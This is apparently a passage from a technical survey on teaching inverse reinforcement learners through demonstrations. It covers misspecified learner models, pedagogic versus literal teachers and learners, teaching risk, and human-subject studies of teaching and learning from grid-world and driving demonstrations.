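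Departures from perfect rationality other than noise can also help the learner. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with eight kinds of bias and gave the learner the correct model of each. Some were short-sighted, some were too optimistic about random events, and some cared mostly about the best moment of a trajectory. In 20 small random worlds with 64 candidate rewards, every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that taught the learner more than perfectly rational behaviour. With trajectories of 30 steps, the most informative demonstrator was an optimist, followed by one that treated the possible results of an action as almost equally likely, and then a noisy-rational one with β = 10.

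A demonstrator that plans less far ahead can be more informative, because its behaviour may vary more with the reward. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap whatever its preferences. The learner's loss was 1.383 nats, and guessing would have given 1.386. A driver who planned three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if it cared enough about speed, and the loss fell to 0.690.

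Chan and colleagues also prove that there are one-state, two-action problems in which a perfectly rational demonstrator reveals nothing about the reward and a noisy-rational one reveals it completely. The rational demonstrator picks the same action under every candidate reward, while the noisy one picks it with a probability that depends on how much better it is than the other action. The proof assumes the learner sees this probability directly. A learner that sees only individual choices needs many of them to estimate it.

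The benefit disappears when the learner has the wrong model of the demonstrator. A learner that treated biased demonstrators as noisy-rational with β = 10 could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. Getting the type of bias right was often enough, even with the wrong severity. A learner that correctly assumed its demonstrator was short-sighted did better than one that assumed noise, even when its formula for short-sightedness was wrong. A teacher who suspects that a learner assumes some bias should therefore identify the type before estimating its strength.

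### A different map, different features or a different prior

The learner may also be wrong about the world in which the demonstrator acts. Suppose a learner choosing between w = 0 and w = 2 does not know that route A exists. It thinks B and C are the only routes, so B, with its single muddy cell, looks like the choice of someone who doesn't mind mud. One demonstration of B lowers this learner's probability of w = 2 from 0.50 to 0.43, but would raise it to 0.68 if the learner had the full map. A teacher can detect the problem when an optimal demonstration lowers the learner's probability of the true reward, and can fix it by showing the learner the missing route.

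*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner assuming a noisy-rational demonstrator can find a reward with the right optimal policies despite many errors in its model, whereas a learner assuming perfect optimality cannot tolerate any. But none of the standard models is robust to wrong transition probabilities or a wrong discount factor.

If the learner is missing a feature, more demonstrations cannot supply it. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe what the learner sees as Aφ(s), where the matrix A may drop or blend the true features. With the target weights scaled to length 1, they define the teaching risk as

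ρ = max w\* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The vectors v are changes in feature counts that the learner cannot see, and ρ measures how much such a change can affect the true reward. It is 0 if everything the learner misses is irrelevant and 1 if it misses everything that matters. If the learner matches the teacher's feature counts to within ε, as it sees them, the difference between their true rewards is less than

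ε / σ + ρ × diam

Here diam is the greatest distance between the feature counts of any two policies, and σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of A.

On the muddy path with a target of 2.5, a learner that counts steps but not mud has a teaching risk of 0.93. Suppose the teacher shows it B, which takes five steps. Taking A three times out of four and C once averages five steps, so the learner treats this mixture as a perfect imitation. But the mixture crosses an average of 1.5 muddy cells instead of one, which loses 1.25 points per walk. A learner that infers a step cost and plans with it takes A every time, losing 1.5. If the teacher shows C, the learner concludes that long walks are good.

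When the learner's features are incomplete, the optimal policy may not be the safest one to demonstrate. Haug and colleagues describe five cells in a row worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that recognises only the middle cell. An optimal teacher moves to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells. The learner sees only that the teacher soon leaves the middle and stays away, so it might do the same at the left-hand end. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst imitation alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left, which loses much less than staying at the left-hand end.

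A better remedy is to teach the missing feature, by pointing it out to a person or adding a sensor to a robot. Haug and colleagues' algorithm picks the feature that reduces the teaching risk most, lets the learner train on demonstrations, and repeats. In 100 random gridworlds, it clearly beat choosing features at random. It did slightly worse than a much slower method that simulated the learner with each possible new feature and had to know the learner's algorithm. Computing the risk requires only a description of what the learner cannot see. Learners in these experiments often did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is cautious.

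An error about the prior matters most in short lessons. Suppose the target is 2 and the teacher thinks the learner's prior is centred on 0 with a variance of 2. As calculated earlier, the teacher shows C in a one-walk lesson, or three Bs and a C in a four-walk lesson. If the prior is really centred on 2, the learner needs no correction, but its most probable penalty rises to 3.11 after the single C and to only 2.46 after the four walks. If the learner gives the target a prior probability of exactly zero, no lesson can teach it that target.

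### A learner that misjudges whether it is being taught

A demonstrator may be teaching or just doing the task, and the learner may assume either. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, analyse the four resulting pairs of human and robot. The literal human, H₀, does the task for its own sake, and the literal robot, R₀, assumes it is watching H₀. The pedagogic human, H₁, acts to inform R₀, and the pedagogic robot, R₁, assumes it is watching H₁.

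Let U(H, R) be the payoff that both share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference or the reward it later earns. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the last because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one holds because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀. The theorem requires that each robot respond perfectly to the human it expects, and that the pedagogic human do no worse with the literal robot than the literal human does. It allows the human to be irrational in other ways. If one side must be wrong about the other, it is better for a literal robot to watch a teacher than for a pedagogic robot to watch someone who isn't teaching.

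The muddy path with candidates 0 and 2 shows how large the difference can be. The teaching walker chooses routes by Ho and colleagues' rule with α = 5. The table gives −log P(true w) averaged over the two candidates, so lower is better. A learner that ignored the walk would score 0.69.

| | Learner assumes the walker is just walking home | Learner assumes the walker is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Walker is teaching | 0.19 | 0.02 |
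| Walker is just walking home | 0.54 | 1.24 |

The worst case occurs when the learner mistakes an ordinary slip for deliberate teaching. A walker with w = 0 who is just going home takes B about 27% of the time. After seeing B, the literal learner gives w = 2 a probability of 0.68, while the learner that expects teaching gives it 0.94, since a teacher with w = 0 would almost always have shown A. The opposite mismatch, in which a literal learner watches a teacher, makes the learner too cautious, and the teacher can correct that by repeating the demonstration.

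Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, some doing a task and others teaching it. The task had eight possible rewards, and the researchers counted how often each robot's best guess was right. As predicted, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot when people were teaching. With simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better.

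One reason is that people asked to teach don't always teach the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

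### Learners that expect teaching

If the learner can rely on its teacher, expecting to be taught should help. Brown and Niekum built such a learner by adding a factor to the ordinary Bayesian likelihood:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−c × gap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R)

The learner calculates the gap for a candidate reward R by finding the demonstrations the teaching algorithm would have chosen for R and comparing their informativeness with that of D. R loses probability if a teacher would have taught it with a set noticeably more or less informative than D. The parameter c is the learner's confidence that it is being taught, and at c = 0 the learner is an ordinary Bayesian learner.

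In one example, a learner watches a single trajectory in a row of orange, white and black cells. Several preferences make that trajectory optimal, and the ordinary learner gives them all the same likelihood. The new learner, which models how its teacher chooses demonstrations, favours the preference that ranks orange and black equally and above white, because a teacher with another preference would have started elsewhere. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, with 50 random rewards, the new learner needed fewer demonstrations than the ordinary one. However, the demonstrations came from the same algorithm that the learner used to model its teacher, so the experiment did not test what happens when the teacher differs from that model.

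*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) has the human and the robot adapt to each other. The human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the team's expected future reward, including the effect of the action on the robot's beliefs. The robot uses the same formula to update its beliefs. The human's choice depends on how the robot will interpret each action, and the robot's interpretation depends on when the human would choose that action. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the end of the task, looking for a choice rule and an interpretation rule that are consistent with each other.

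A simulated human and robot cooked one of four recipes, and only the human knew which one. The table shows how often the team made the right meal.

| Simulated human | Human ignores the robot's inferences, standard learner | Both sides adapt |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large when the human is fairly consistent and small when the human is very noisy. But the simulated human followed the model exactly, and Milli and Dragan's results suggest that real people would not.

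There may also be more than one pair of rules that fit each other. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who presses a red or blue button to ask for a red or blue object. Swapping the colors' meanings would work equally well, as long as both sides did so. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the obvious convention, but this does not follow from the mathematics.

On the muddy path, a teacher and learner could agree that A means w = 4, B means w = 0 and C means w = 2. One walk would then teach any of the three penalties with certainty. This is called collusion, and it defeats the purpose of demonstrating because the routes become arbitrary signals. Anyone else who saw a walker take the muddiest route would conclude that the walker did not mind mud. The code would also fail with a new learner, or if the teacher wanted to teach a fourth penalty.

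A literal learner cannot form a private code with its teacher, because its likelihood fixes what each route means. The pedagogic robot in Milli and Dragan's analysis is partly protected too, since it assumes its teacher is teaching a literal learner. Teaching and learning rules that only have to fit each other lack this protection. A designer can check for a private code by giving the same lesson to a fresh literal learner. If the lesson lowers that learner's probability for the target reward, it probably depends on a code.

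Building a learner to expect teaching therefore makes most sense when the same designer also controls the teaching program. When the demonstrators are people whose intentions are unknown, the literal learner is safer.

### Checking the learner model

The teacher can test its model of the learner by offering the learner choices that were not in the lesson. Suppose the earlier learner with candidates 0 and 2 plans with its average estimate of the penalty. After one showing of C, the teacher asks it to choose between crossing three muddy cells and walking five extra steps. If β is 1, the average estimate is 1.88, so the learner expects to lose 5.6 points in the mud and takes the detour. If β is ½, the estimate is 1.56 and the learner crosses the mud.

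A learner that crosses the mud might instead have β = 1 and a prior of only 0.2 on w = 2. After one showing of C, it would give the target a probability of 0.80, close to the 0.78 from the learner with β = ½. A second showing separates the two learners, because an error in the prior shifts the log-odds once, while an error in β changes how much every demonstration adds. The learner with the unfavourable prior then gives the target 0.98, and the learner with β = ½ gives it 0.93. If they must choose between crossing ten muddy cells and taking 19 extra steps, the first learner takes the detour and the second crosses. The teacher can then plan again, showing C once more to the first learner or twice more to the second.

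The teacher can check whether a learner sees mud by asking it to choose between two routes of equal length, one muddy and one dry. A learner that cannot see mud has no reason to prefer either. To find out whether a learner expects teaching, the teacher can show it B once and check whether it becomes much more confident than the literal model predicts. A learner with a high β would also become much more confident, so the teacher should repeat the test with a walk that the learner knows was not meant to teach it.

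The teacher should judge a learner model by how well it predicts what the learner will conclude from a new lesson, not just by how well it fits past data. Milli and Dragan make a similar point about models of demonstrators, using an example with two rewards and three possible observations. One model makes nine recorded observations four times as likely as the other does, but inferring the rewards with the other model gives the true rewards a higher joint probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125. (The paper prints an extra factor of ⅔, which would reverse the result.) The first model fits better because of an observation that only one reward could produce, from which the reward is easy to infer anyway.

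If the teacher is still unsure which β is right after the tests, it can choose the lesson whose worst result is least bad. In the earlier example with a 2% prior on w = 3, B gives the target a probability of 0.67 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 5, while C gives it 0.87 and 0.25. The teacher should therefore show B and then test the learner again.

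## What people do when they teach and learn by demonstration

Algorithms chose most of the demonstrations described so far, and most of the learners were programs. Human teachers have to find good demonstrations by intuition, and their students have no known β and may not reason about rewards at all. Psychologists and roboticists have studied human teachers and learners, mostly by having online volunteers play simple games on small grids.

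### Showing and doing

Ho and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people teach the way their model predicts. The learner in that model is noisy-rational and uses the action form.

In the first experiment, 60 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk moved around a grid with three possible goals, and all of them knew which goal was correct. One group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. The other group had to show a partner where the goal was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did.

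To reach one of the goals, a person could go up and then right, or right and then up. The two routes are equally long, but someone heading for the goal in the lower right corner might also go right first. The model therefore predicts that a teacher will go up first. Ho and colleagues counted how often people entered this goal, and one other, from the side the model predicts. The average was 1.82 times per goal in the showing group and 1.05 in the doing group (p < 0.001).

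The paper describes these scores as out of 3, but the trial order it lists includes one of the two goals only twice. If the list is right, people took the model's route on 73% of that goal's trials when showing and 42% when doing. That would also explain why people averaged 1.15 on this goal and 1.73 on the other, since 1.15 out of 2 and 1.73 out of 3 are both about 58%.

People in the showing group swerved more than those in the doing group on the way to the third goal, in the lower right corner, although the model predicts no difference there. Of the three trials with this goal, people in the showing group changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83, compared with 0.26 in the doing group (p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the paths. They suggest that people swerve to signal that they are heading directly for the goal, since a staircase is the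 closest thing to a straight line on a grid. If so, the model doesn't fully capture what people consider a clear path.

The second experiment tested how people teach the value of tiles on the way to a goal. Another 60 people crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants first practised with all eight. One group then crossed the grid knowing which colours were safe. The other group also knew that a partner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus. The table compares the two groups' behaviour, leaving out two people whose data were incomplete.

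| Average per person | Showing | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first one | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Returns to a state already visited | 1.38 | 0.10 |

All three differences are significant at p < 0.01. The paper gives a t value of 2.82 for the last row, about half what the printed means and standard errors imply, but the difference is significant either way. The model predicts all three behaviours. Staying on a safe purple tile when a white one is available gives the learner evidence about purple, and stepping back and forth between safe colours repeats that evidence.

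Ho and colleagues also fitted two models to each group, one of a noisy-rational planner and one of a teacher. The planner model fitted the doing group better, and the teacher model fitted the showing group better. The teacher model has four free parameters and the planner model has one, but this extra flexibility cannot fully explain the result, because the teacher model fitted the doing group worse.

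Finally, they gave people's demonstrations to the same maximum-likelihood learner that had already learned well from the model's demonstrations. This learner, which also assumes a noisy-rational demonstrator, inferred rewards closer to the true ones from people who were showing than from people who were doing.

### Whether people give up reward to teach

In the second experiment, the showing group sent clearer signals than the doing group and still won about as many points (p = 0.80). The task made this easy, because steps did not lose points and looping between two safe tiles took only time. In the first experiment, the clearer route was no longer than the other one, and the showing group's bonus did not depend on their own success.

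An exaggerated demonstration, by contrast, lowers the demonstrator's reward, as detour C does on the muddy path for a walker with a penalty of 2. These two experiments show that people pick the clearest of several equally good routes and add signals that don't lower their reward. They don't show whether people would take the detour, or how long a detour they would accept.

People also choose the best demonstration less consistently than an optimal teacher would. The best-fitting value of α was 1 for five of the eight rewards, and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. At α = 1, the muddy-path teacher described earlier showed the best route only 54% of the time.

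In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues study demonstrators who want both to do a task and to teach it. As in Milli and Dragan's analysis, each side may be literal or reason about the other. The levels of reasoning could continue forever, but they say a few are enough to predict behaviour in practice. Participants either demonstrated by moving a circle across coloured tiles or observed someone else's moves. Ho and colleagues report that their framework captures how people change their actions to show what they know about rewards or about causes and effects. They also use it to explain studies of infants and children, whose imitation may depend on whether they take an adult's actions literally or as a message.

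Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, tested whether people learn more from watching someone show a task than from watching someone just do it. They played existing demonstrations of both kinds to new participants, and told them either that the demonstrator meant to communicate or that the demonstrator did not. Participants learned more when the demonstrator had been showing the task, and also when they interpreted the behaviour as showing.

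The second result differs from Milli and Dragan's finding that a pedagogic robot did no better than a literal one with people who were teaching. Human observers' expectations of how people teach may be more accurate than the robot's model was.

Neither result separates exaggeration from the other things people do when they demonstrate. The most direct evidence that exaggeration helps human observers is still Dragan and Srinivasa's study of the swerving dot, in which a moderate swerve helped people guess the goal early but a wide one confused them.

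### Telling people how to teach

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, asked whether a few sentences of advice make people better teachers. Their learner assumes that demonstrators always act optimally, and their algorithm picks the demonstrations that leave the smallest set of possible reward weights. In simulations on four navigation tasks, a learner that saw optimal paths from random starts needed more demonstrations than one taught by the algorithm, about 16 times as many in the first two tasks and about 8 times as many in the other two.

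Eighty people on Mechanical Turk then taught one task each, for 25 cents and a chance at a $4 prize for the best teacher. Half were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half were also told that good paths show the robot every type of terrain and which way to go where there are several reasonable options, and that a path teaches little if the alternatives are obviously bad. The table gives the results for ten people in each group. Uncertainty is the share of possible weights that the learner could not rule out.

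| Task | Optimal teachers, no advice | Optimal teachers, advice | Uncertainty, no advice | Uncertainty, advice | Uncertainty, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: two terrains with equal cost | 3 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2: one terrain costs ten times more | 0 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| 3: two equal goals | 2 | 6 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 4: one goal worth twice the other | 0 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

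Five of 40 people taught optimally without advice, and 17 of 40 did with it. The drop in uncertainty is statistically significant only in the second task (p < 0.05). In the paper's text it is the third task instead, but the means and standard deviations in its table support the second. Even with advice, people were far from optimal. Some thought the longest path would be the most informative, some started very close to the goal, and some gave too few demonstrations.

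The study could not show whether participants would exaggerate, because they could choose only where a demonstration started. When they clicked on a square, the program drew the optimal path from there. Cakmak and Lopes did this to prevent mistakes, but it also prevented participants from demonstrating suboptimal paths that would have been useful for teaching.

The advice would also be less useful with a noisy-rational learner. Its main point is to start where two options are nearly equally good. Suppose a walker with a mud penalty of 2.5 takes 12 extra steps to avoid five muddy cells. A hard-rational learner concludes from this one walk that the penalty is at least 2.4. A noisy-rational learner with β = 1 also learns that mud matters a lot, but under its model the detour is only 1.65 times as likely with a penalty of 2.5 as with 2.3. It would need ten such walks to favour 2.5 over 2.3 by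 99 to 1.

### Robots that teach people their rewards

A passenger in a self-driving car may want to know in advance whether it will cut in front of other cars or wait behind them. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) taught people a simulated car's reward function by choosing which driving situations to show them. The car always drove optimally, so the study tested the choice of situations, not exaggerated driving. The researchers chose from 21,216 situations, each with three lanes and one other car. The reward had five features, including distance from the other car and change of speed.

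The car chose its examples using a model of the learner, and the researchers compared six such models. The first was hard-rational. The other five assumed that people infer only approximately. They differed in whether a reward that fits an example badly is ruled out or just becomes less probable, and in how they measured the fit. Each compared the observed trajectory with the one that would be optimal under the candidate reward, using either the reward lost, the physical distance between the two, or whether both followed the same strategy, such as merging in front. The model that lowers probabilities according to lost reward is the trajectory form of the noisy-rational learner.

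The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched the examples that one model had selected. Then, in six new situations, they chose the car's trajectory from four options and rated their confidence. A correct choice scored the confidence rating, and a wrong one scored its negative.

People learned best with the models that measured physical distance and worst with those that measured lost reward, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Whether a model eliminated rewards or lowered their probability made no significant difference. The best single model eliminated every reward whose optimal trajectory was physically too far from the one on screen. People learned better with it than with the hard-rational model (p = 0.025), but this comparison probably overstates its advantage because the researchers picked it as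 the best of five after seeing the results.

The hard-rational model chose just one example, in which every candidate reward leads to a slightly different trajectory. A perfect observer could identify the reward immediately, but a person watching a small animation cannot see such differences. This probably also explains why physical distance worked better than lost reward. People seem to keep considering a reward if it would have produced a similar-looking trajectory.

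The noisy-rational model's low ranking in this study is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because Huang and colleagues did not fit β to people. For each approximate model, they tried eleven values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and chose the one that led the algorithm to show the largest number of different examples, as long as those examples raised the probability of the true reward by at least 0.1, so the noisy-rational model may have done badly because its β was wrong.

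A car that showed optimal driving in eight random situations, without choosing them to teach, did almost as well as the best model, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.23, with 28 people in the new group). Huang and colleagues found a reason in people's errors. People who had seen the car merge in front but never behind tended to think it always merged in front, and they did worse on the unseen case than people who had seen neither.

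The researchers therefore added examples until the car had shown every strategy it might use, and tested this on 53 more people. Combining the best learner model with full coverage beat the random examples (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple tests). Random examples with full coverage did not significantly beat random examples without it (p = 0.159). The effect of coverage itself was marginal (reported p = 0.07), although the F value printed beside it would give a p of about 0.18.

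A Bayesian learner would be less likely to make this mistake, because under its model a car with a moderate preference for speed sometimes has reason to wait. In a later journal version with the same title, Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) conclude that their candidate models do not fully capture how people extrapolate from examples, and propose a stronger one.

### More informative demonstrations that do not help

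If people were hard-rational learners, demonstrations that rule out more rewards would teach them more. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested this with 162 online participants in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their three grid games, a robot delivers a package and avoids mud if the detour is short enough. The penalty for a muddy cell is three times the penalty for a step. The researchers replaced the mud with coloured shapes so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about mud. Participants watched optimal demonstrations and then had to find the robot's best route in six new grids.

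In the first study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per game. One group saw the set that Brown and Niekum's method picks for a hard-rational learner. The medium- and low-information groups saw the same number of demonstrations, but theirs ruled out fewer possible rewards. The group with the most informative demonstrations found the best route 61% of the time, compared with 65% for the medium group and 67% for the low group. The differences are not significant (p = 0.30), but the theory predicts the opposite order. People also rated the most informative demonstrations as the least informative.

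In the second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. Some saw them in order of increasing difficulty, some saw the same ones in reverse, and some saw only highly informative ones. The order made no difference overall (p = 0.98). People who had seen only highly informative demonstrations did best on the hardest tests, with 46% correct compared with 34% for those who had seen demonstrations in order of increasing difficulty. The hard tests resembled the highly informative demonstrations, so people may have been copying what they had seen.

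Simple pictures helped more reliably. People got 45% of the hardest tests right when successive demonstrations looked alike except for the one change that mattered and had no irrelevant obstacles, compared with 31% when the demonstrations differed in ways that didn't matter and included irrelevant obstacles (p < 0.001). A learner that infers rewards from feature counts would ignore the layout of the picture.

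In every group, people got fewer than half of the hardest tests right, although five demonstrations should have been enough for a hard-rational learner to learn everything it could. The researchers' measure of informativeness predicted how hard the tests were. Across both studies, people got 89% of tests right when a wide range of reward weights would lead to the correct route, 68% in the middle group of tests, and 36% when only a narrow range would.

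The demonstrations may have fallen short partly because people compare them with the wrong alternatives. The standard inequalities compare the robot's route with routes that deviate by one action and then return to the best policy, whereas a person probably imagines a complete alternative plan. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives an example in which a robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, and the person concludes that mud is bad. In the next grid, avoiding mud would take four extra steps. The person expects a detour, but the robot walks through the mud, so they learn that the penalty has an upper limit.

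The new algorithm samples rewards that the person might still believe in, works out the route each one would lead to, and shows the demonstration that rules out the most rewards. The learner model is still hard-rational, but it now keeps track of what the person expects. Half of the 216 participants saw demonstrations from the new algorithm, and half saw demonstrations from the earlier method. All the sets of demonstrations ultimately ruled out the same share of possible rewards, so a hard-rational learner would have learned equally much from any of them.

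| Tests | Earlier method | New algorithm | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 83% | 0.002 |
| Hard | 37% | 44% | 0.048 |

Overall there was no significant difference (p = 0.49). People who saw the surprising demonstrations reported more mental effort and took longer on the tests. One of the two groups that used the new algorithm scored 75% on easy tests and accounted for almost all of the loss on them. The other group, which first saw demonstrations with only some of the features, scored 91%. Introducing features gradually may keep people from getting confused, although it had no significant effect when averaged over both methods.

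### Correcting a robot's mistakes

Narayan tested whether people learn from a robot's mistakes when they know the actions are mistakes. Her learner model, described earlier, lies between the hard-rational and noisy-rational models.

All 39 participants watched the same optimal demonstrations in two of the grid games. Only the practice questions between demonstrations differed. One group predicted the robot's route, a second also explained their prediction, and a third saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and corrected it. Narayan based the wrong routes on the most common errors in an earlier study. Participants took a test immediately afterward, and 30 of them returned for another a day or so later.

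The type of practice had no significant effect on the number of correct routes in either the immediate test (p = 0.53) or the delayed one (p = 0.87), or on how much reward people's routes lost. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the third got slightly worse, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.59 for correct routes). Narayan takes it as a sign of better retention, though each group had only 8 to 12 people by the delayed test. She estimates that such a study needs at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

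Most of the 363 explanations that people wrote discussed what the robot gains and loses, for example that a detour to a recharging station would take more energy than it gave back. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mainly reasoned this way, and they predicted the robot's routes better than most of the others. Only two mainly copied earlier demonstrations. Two coders agreed on the type of reasoning in 78% of the cases that both had read. The comparison can't show whether reasoning about rewards helps people predict robots or whether good predictors tend to reason that way.

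Lee and colleagues found the same mixture in the comments from their 2021 study. More comments resembled inference about rewards than copying, and inference-like comments were more common in the study with five demonstrations than in the one with two or three. They warn that the tutorials may have encouraged inference by explaining that a score adds up weighted features.

### What participants knew in advance

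Participants in these studies knew a lot about the possible rewards in advance. Ho and colleagues' participants had practised with all eight possible rewards before they taught any of them, and Lee and colleagues told people which features mattered, so they had to infer only the weights. The hardest of these grid games had only three features. A passenger in a real car does not know whether the driver's behaviour depends on the other cars, the road surface or the time of day. Huang and colleagues assume that people know the relevant features and leave the problem of agreeing on them to future work.

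Demonstrations may still be safer than language when the teacher and learner perceive the situation differently. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared the two in a cooperative game and found that differences in perception impaired teaching by language more. But demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. Lee and colleagues' participants also struggled with nuance, since they could usually tell that the robot would try to avoid mud, but not how many extra steps it would take to do so.
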